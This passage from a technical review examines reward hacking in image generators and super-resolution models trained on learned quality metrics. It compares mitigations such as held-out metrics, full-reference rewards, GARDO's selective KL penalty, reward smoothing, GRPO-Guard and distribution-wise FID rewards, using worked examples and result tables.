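- The score improves on at least 60% of the feedback scenes.
- The output passes checks for clipped pixel values, exaggerated edges and changes in content.

These rules alone would not prevent hacking. An edit must raise the score on at least 20 of the 32 feedback scenes. If a useless edit had an even chance of raising the score on each scene, it would meet that condition 11% of the time, or about 110 times in 1,020 attempts. The other conditions would reject some of these edits, but a long search still gives useless edits many chances to pass by luck. The protocol therefore reserves MANIQA, NIQE and a set of unseen scenes for the final test.

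The reserved metrics are a weak point. MANIQA can reward over-sharpening, as MUSIQ does, and NIQE was barely better than chance at predicting people's choices between super-resolution results. In the planned human test, which matters more, thirty people would each compare 60 pairs of unlabelled outputs next to the low-resolution input, with the option to report a tie or flag changed content. The 1,800 judgments would be split across six combinations of restoration model and language model, 300 for each. The margin of error would be about 6 percentage points at best, and larger if judgments of the same scene are correlated.

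Zheng and Zheng have not run this main study. Their paper includes figures for diffusion models and human preference, but they write that those studies are still needed, so the figures are not evidence. They did run two experiments on small networks, without a language model or any learned quality metric. In one, a numerical search adjusted three values that shift the red, green and blue of every pixel, to bring the average colours of 16 feedback photographs close to those of a separate collection.

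When the photographs had an artificial colour cast, the search reduced one network's distance from the target colours on 28 unseen photographs from 0.984 to 0.422. When there was no cast to correct, the feedback loss still fell, but the distance on unseen photographs rose from 0.188 to 0.423, so testing on new scenes revealed the failure without a second metric. The feedback photographs showed scenes with different colours, and the search corrected this difference as if it were an error.

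### Adding the original to the reward

If the developer has the original photographs, a full-reference term in the reward can penalise changes that would raise a no-reference score. *IRPO* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined the two kinds of score in its reward to improve AdaIR, a network that removes haze, rain, noise and blur and brightens dark pictures. AdaIR normally gives one output for each input, so the team added small components that randomly vary how it separates and recombines coarse and fine detail, which gives GRPO several versions to compare.

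In the setting that worked best for haze removal, the reward was

$$R = 0.6\,R_{\text{general}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{expert}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{task}}$$

The general part consists of LPIPS (25%), similarity between CLIP's vectors for the output and the original (25%), PSNR (20%), SSIM (15%) and an aesthetic score (15%). The aesthetic score has only 9% of the total weight across all three parts. The expert part is a grade from a vision-language model that sees the input, the output and the original. The task part targets a specific kind of damage, such as noise. Training also uses a pixel loss to pull the best-scoring version towards the original, and includes only the 30% of examples on which AdaIR had done worst.

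Average PSNR across five tasks rose from 30.20 to 31.13 decibels. On five collections of real damaged photographs that the model had not trained on, it rose from 20.30 to 23.73. Only part of this gain comes from the reward, since a version with the same added components but only supervised training reached 30.75 and 22.16. PSNR was itself part of the reward, but DISTS, NIQE and MUSIQ, which were not, also improved.

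The choice of weights affects fidelity. On haze removal, raising the expert weight to 0.4 and lowering the general weight to 0.3 reduced PSNR from 32.31 to 31.45. A weighted sum lets a model trade one quality for another, so a large enough gain in appearance can outweigh a loss of fidelity. The choice of full-reference term also matters. As described earlier, combining squared error with MUSIQ made SeeSR invent more false detail.

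Text-to-image models have no original image to compare their output with, so developers combine rewards for different qualities. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a model rewarded only by GenEval, an automatic check of the number, colours and positions of objects, produced simplified compositions with missing backgrounds. It recommends training on several rewards. Combining rewards can restore qualities that one of them measures, but it cannot correct a bias they all share.

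### Penalties for leaving the starting model

The KL penalty works without an original, because it discourages outputs that were unlikely before training. According to *GARDO*, training that reached the exact optimum would change the odds of one image against another by a factor that depends on Δ, the first image's lead in reward:

$$\text{odds after training}=e^{\Delta/\beta}\times\text{odds before training}$$

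Suppose a flawed image and a sound one start out equally likely, but the metric wrongly scores the flawed one 0.2 higher. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, the flawed image becomes 7.4 times as likely as the sound one, and with β = 0.4, only 1.6 times as likely. But the increase shrinks by the same amount for an image that deserves its 0.2 higher score, so a stronger penalty limits good changes as well as bad ones.

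*GARDO* tries to avoid this cost by penalising only the images with the most suspicious rewards. For each image, it computes the share of the batch that the image beats on the training reward. It then subtracts the average of the same shares under two other models, the LAION aesthetic predictor and ImageReward:

$$U(x)=w\big(\tilde R(x)\big)-\frac{1}{2}\Big[w\big(\hat R_1(x)\big)+w\big(\hat R_2(x)\big)\Big]$$

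An image that beats 95% of the batch on the reward but only 30% and 20% on the other two gets a U of 0.70. If it beat 90% and 80% on the other two, U would be 0.10. The KL penalty applies only to roughly the top 10% of images by U. *GARDO* also periodically resets the reference model to the current model, so the penalty does not hold back training later.

The method also protects variety by multiplying each positive advantage by the image's distance from the most similar image in its group, measured with DINOv3 features. It leaves negative advantages unchanged, so a bad image gains nothing from being unusual.

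The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 2,000 steps of training on GenEval. HPSv3 is a newer relative of HPSv2, and neither it nor PickScore influenced the training.

| Training | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty on every image | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
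| GARDO without the diversity part | 0.95 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO reached the same GenEval score as unpenalised training and kept most of the starting model's quality. The ordinary penalty gave the best PickScore and HPSv3, but progress on GenEval was slower. The run with that penalty also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. A strong penalty can limit what a model learns. In a counting test, models trained to draw one to nine objects had to draw ten. GARDO succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 9% for GRPO with a strong penalty on every image and 1% for the starting model.

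However, these rewards measure objects and text, not image quality. *GARDO* also covers HPSv2 as a reward for FLUX.1-dev, where plain GRPO added unnecessary detail and GARDO's example images look more restrained. Selective penalties should work less well for image-quality rewards. If HPSv2, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor all gave high scores to strong colour, U would be low for an over-saturated image and the penalty would not apply. *GARDO* also counts the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward among its "unseen" metrics, although it uses them to choose which images to penalise. Resetting the reference is also risky because any flaw the model has learned by then becomes part of the new reference.

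*TMPO* (2026) argues that GRPO converges on one high-scoring kind of image even with a KL penalty. It instead trains the model to generate images in proportion to an exponential of their rewards. If two styles score 1.0 and 0.9 and the scale factor is 10, the model should generate the first 73% of the time and the second 27%, whereas pure maximisation would produce only the first. This preserves variety, but if the higher-scoring style is flawed, it would still make up 73% of the output.

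### Smoothing the reward

A tiny change to an image can raise some rewards sharply. Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, make such peaks less attractive. Before computing the training gradient, their method moves the generated image a short distance ρ in the direction that lowers its score fastest. To a first approximation, the score at the new position is

$$r\!\left(x-\rho\,\frac{\nabla r(x)}{\lVert\nabla r(x)\rVert}\right)\approx r(x)-\rho\,\lVert\nabla r(x)\rVert$$

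An image whose score falls from 0.9 to 0.3 under this shift therefore becomes less attractive than one whose score falls from 0.8 to 0.75. The method also similarly shifts the generator's parameters. It leaves the reward model unchanged, so it needs no new human data.

Kim and Sim measured the sharpness of HPSv2 around a model's outputs while training on that reward. Sharpness correlated with PickScore at −0.80 and with ImageReward at −0.67. This fits the idea that hacking tends to occur at sharp peaks in the reward, but the measurements come from one training run, so the correlations could arise just because sharpness and the two scores all drifted over time.

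The next table gives results for Stable Diffusion 1.5, trained on HPSv2 with three methods that use the reward's gradient directly.

| Training method | HPSv2.1 | HPSv2.1 with smoothing | PickScore | PickScore with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.57 | – | 20.55 | – |
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 | 28.28 | 20.67 | 20.91 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 32.02 | 20.21 | 21.53 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 35.81 | 21.96 | 22.13 |

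The model trained with AlignProp had a higher reward but a lower PickScore than the untrained model, which is the pattern expected from reward hacking. Smoothing reversed the fall in PickScore. It also raised the training reward, HPSv2.1, in every case, so part of the benefit may come from better optimisation. In a study of larger models with 17 people, participants preferred the appearance of the smoothed versions in 57% to 65% of comparisons. Kim and Sim say this study is too small for firm conclusions.

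Smoothing cannot correct a gradual bias in the reward. If a reward rises linearly with colour saturation, smoothing lowers all scores equally. More saturation still raises the reward, so the generator will keep adding colour.

### Corrections to GRPO

GRPO has a built-in limit on how fast it changes the model, and Wang, Liang and colleagues found that it fails for flow matching. At each step, training computes the ratio ρ between the new and old models' probabilities of the result. For an advantage A, it maximises

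$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

Clipping replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest limit. Once the model has made a high-scoring result 1 + ε times as likely, making it even more likely in that update brings no further gain.

In a flow matching model, the result of a step is an average prediction plus random noise. If d is the distance between the old and new predictions, in units of the noise's standard deviation, the logarithm of the ratio is

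$$\log\rho=-\frac{d^2}{2}-d\,z$$

where z is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The first term is always negative. With d = 4, the logarithm has a mean of −8 and a standard deviation of 4, so the ratio exceeds 1 in only 2.3% of cases. Well-scoring results therefore rarely reach the upper limit, and training can keep pushing them. The size of d also depends on the amount of noise, so one range does not suit all the steps.

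GRPO-Guard adds d²/2 back and multiplies the result by the standard deviation of the noise. This centres the logarithm on zero and removes the direct effect of the noise level. It also evens out how much each denoising step influences training. With this correction, the gold score stayed stable at rewards similar to those of ordinary Flow-GRPO. The supplement to *GRPO-Guard* reports that people clearly preferred the corrected version for image quality in comparisons of 100 pairs. Training for legible text also progressed faster with GRPO-Guard than with a KL penalty.

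However, clipping limits the size of each update but not its direction. If a metric consistently rewards bright colours, many small updates can shift the model towards them as far as a few large ones. The human tests covered rewards for objects and legible text. The supplement describes hacking under PickScore, which is closer to an image quality metric, as relatively minor, so the results with PickScore give less evidence of how well the correction works.

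Another possible intervention is to calculate advantages without dividing by the standard deviation, so that trivial differences in reward count for less. *GARDO* found that this change alone raised HPSv3 only from 6.73 to 6.91 after GenEval training, still far below the starting model's 9.70.

Super-linear advantage shaping makes an advantage's influence grow faster than its size, for example by squaring the size and keeping the sign. Advantages of 0.45 and 1.34 then become 0.20 and 1.80, so the larger one counts about nine times as much as the smaller instead of three. This reduces the effect of small and possibly meaningless differences within a group. But the image that exploits the metric best may have the largest advantage, and the shaping would then strengthen the hack.

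### Rewards for sets of images

A metric that scores images one at a time cannot penalise a generator for producing the same picture repeatedly. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, rewarded whole sets of images with the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. It compares the features that a recognition network finds in real and generated images:

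$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\text{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The vectors μ hold the average features of the real and generated sets, the matrices Σ record how the features vary together, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. A lower FID is better. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If real photographs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a generator that always returns the same picture with a feature value of 0 gets an FID of 1, while one that matches the real mean and standard deviation gets 0.

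FID normally requires about 50,000 images, far too many for every training step. The team instead kept a set of 5,000 generated images and replaced 50 of them with new ones from the same categories. The negative FID of the changed set became the shared reward for those 50 images. Every ten steps, the current model generated a fresh set. Computing the reward took 8% of the training time.

Training the image generator SiT on FID in this way lowered its FID from 8.30 to 5.77. A version trained on ImageReward until that score stopped rising had an FID of 34.26, and its images had strange rainbow patterns and little variety. The FID comparison favours the model trained on FID. More convincingly, the same kind of distance computed with a different network, DINOv2, also fell, from 230 to 165. Recall, which estimates how much of the variety in real images the generator covers, fell from 0.753 to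 0.726, while a related measure, coverage, improved.

This reward also has limits. FID compares only the features' averages and how they vary together, so different sets of images can get the same score. In the one-feature example, a generator that produces only the values −1 and +1, equally often, also scores a perfect 0. A few badly distorted pictures among thousands barely change the score. The experiments used fixed ImageNet categories, and the team notes that arbitrary text prompts would require a new way to build representative sets.

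### Limiting changes by spatial frequency

Many hacks add fine patterns, which suggests treating coarse and fine detail differently. *RFSR* (2024) introduced this idea to super-resolution training with rewards. It constrains the low frequencies of the output during the early denoising steps to keep the structure stable, and applies quality rewards only in the later steps.

This order follows the way diffusion and flow matching models build an image. In flow matching, the image at time t is a mixture of (1 − t) parts picture and t parts noise, and generation runs from t = 1 to t = 0. A pattern with power P matches noise of power 1 when

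$$\frac{1-t}{t}=\frac{1}{\sqrt P}$$

Suppose a broad shape has a power of 100. If power falls with the square of the frequency, a pattern ten times finer has a power of 1. The broad shape emerges from the noise at t = 0.91 and the fine pattern only at t = 0.5. The early steps therefore determine most of the layout, so a reward applied later mainly affects detail.

A simple low-frequency constraint compares blurred copies of the output and the original. With a blur whose standard deviation is 4 pixels, a wrong pattern that repeats every 100 pixels keeps 94% of its squared error, while one that repeats every 10 pixels keeps 0.2%. A uniform change in brightness or colour keeps all of it. The constraint can therefore protect layout and colour, but it barely restricts fine texture, which is where metrics such as MUSIQ are easiest to exploit in super-resolution. *RFSR* also penalises changes in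 style, to counter a stylised look that it attributes to reward hacking, so the low-frequency constraint was not sufficient by itself.

Spectral Evolution Search, the 2026 method by Ye and colleagues, instead varies only the low frequencies of the starting noise, searching for noise that leads to a higher score while leaving the generator unchanged. Measurements by Ye and colleagues, described earlier, showed that the high frequencies have little effect on the finished picture. Leaving them out saves effort because the search has fewer numbers to adjust. If it kept only the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction, for example, it would have 64 times fewer.

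The restriction also makes it harder to build a faint pixel pattern that inflates the metric's score. But low frequencies control brightness, colour and layout, so the search can still change those. It could turn a black duck white, as happened when Tang and colleagues used brightness as the reward.

### Is reward hacking a high-frequency problem?

The evidence for this view comes mainly from restoration and compression. Training on VMAF NEG produced checkerboards and fine lines, and adding MUSIQ to a super-resolution loss produced stripes and alternating coloured pixels. In these tasks, the input or an added full-reference loss largely determines the layout and colours, so the model has the most freedom in fine detail.

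Colour and brightness hacks can mostly affect low frequencies, which contradicts the general claim. Adding the same amount of red to every pixel changes only the image's average colour, its zero-frequency component. The harmful colour shift in Zheng and Zheng's experiment was of this kind. Raising saturation multiplies colour differences by the same factor at every frequency, but those differences are usually strongest at low frequencies, so most of the change occurs there. Training on HPSv2 made pictures too bright and too colourful in this way, although it also crowded them with detail.

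Reward hacking can also damage composition. The *GRPO-Guard* supplement shows that a hacked model's predicted images contained little beyond the main objects in a simple arrangement, even in the noisiest denoising steps. In the last steps, the model had lost much of its ability to refine detail, and noise remained in the finished picture, so the damage covered the whole range of frequencies. *GARDO* found blurred backgrounds after training for legible text, so hacking can remove fine detail too.

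A frequency limit therefore helps only against known weaknesses of a particular metric. A super-resolution model trained on MUSIQ needs a constraint on fine detail, while a text-to-image model trained on HPSv2 needs one on colour and brightness at least as much as on fine detail. The unrequested people and changed faces described earlier have no characteristic frequency, so any check for them has to examine what the picture shows.

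### Is reinforcement learning harder to hack?

Hong and colleagues cite the hypothesis that access to a metric's gradient makes hacking easier. This is plausible for faint patterns, because without the gradient, reinforcement learning has to find useful changes among its own samples.

Reinforcement learning can amplify a rare flaw if it raises the score. Suppose one image in a thousand has such a flaw, and each update increases the odds of that flaw by 10%. After 73 updates, about half the images will have it. Training finds visible changes such as stronger colours even more easily, because some samples in almost every group will be more colourful than others.

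The experiments do not support a general advantage for reinforcement learning. Hong and colleagues used reinforcement learning throughout and found artefacts under every reward they tried, and Flow-GRPO degraded pictures in both *GARDO* and *GRPO-Guard*. In *FinPercep-RM*, GRPO harmed held-out scores slightly more than a gradient method did. Gradient methods also differ greatly from one another. In Kim and Sim's results, ReFL raised HPSv2.1 far more than AlignProp did and also improved PickScore, which AlignProp lowered.

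A fair comparison would train the same generator on the same metric with both approaches, stop each at the same score, and ask people to judge the images. It would also need several metrics, since the results may favour reinforcement learning with a metric that over-rewards faint patterns but show no difference with one that over-rewards bright colour. Until someone runs that test, the choice of algorithm is a poor reason to skip the other safeguards.
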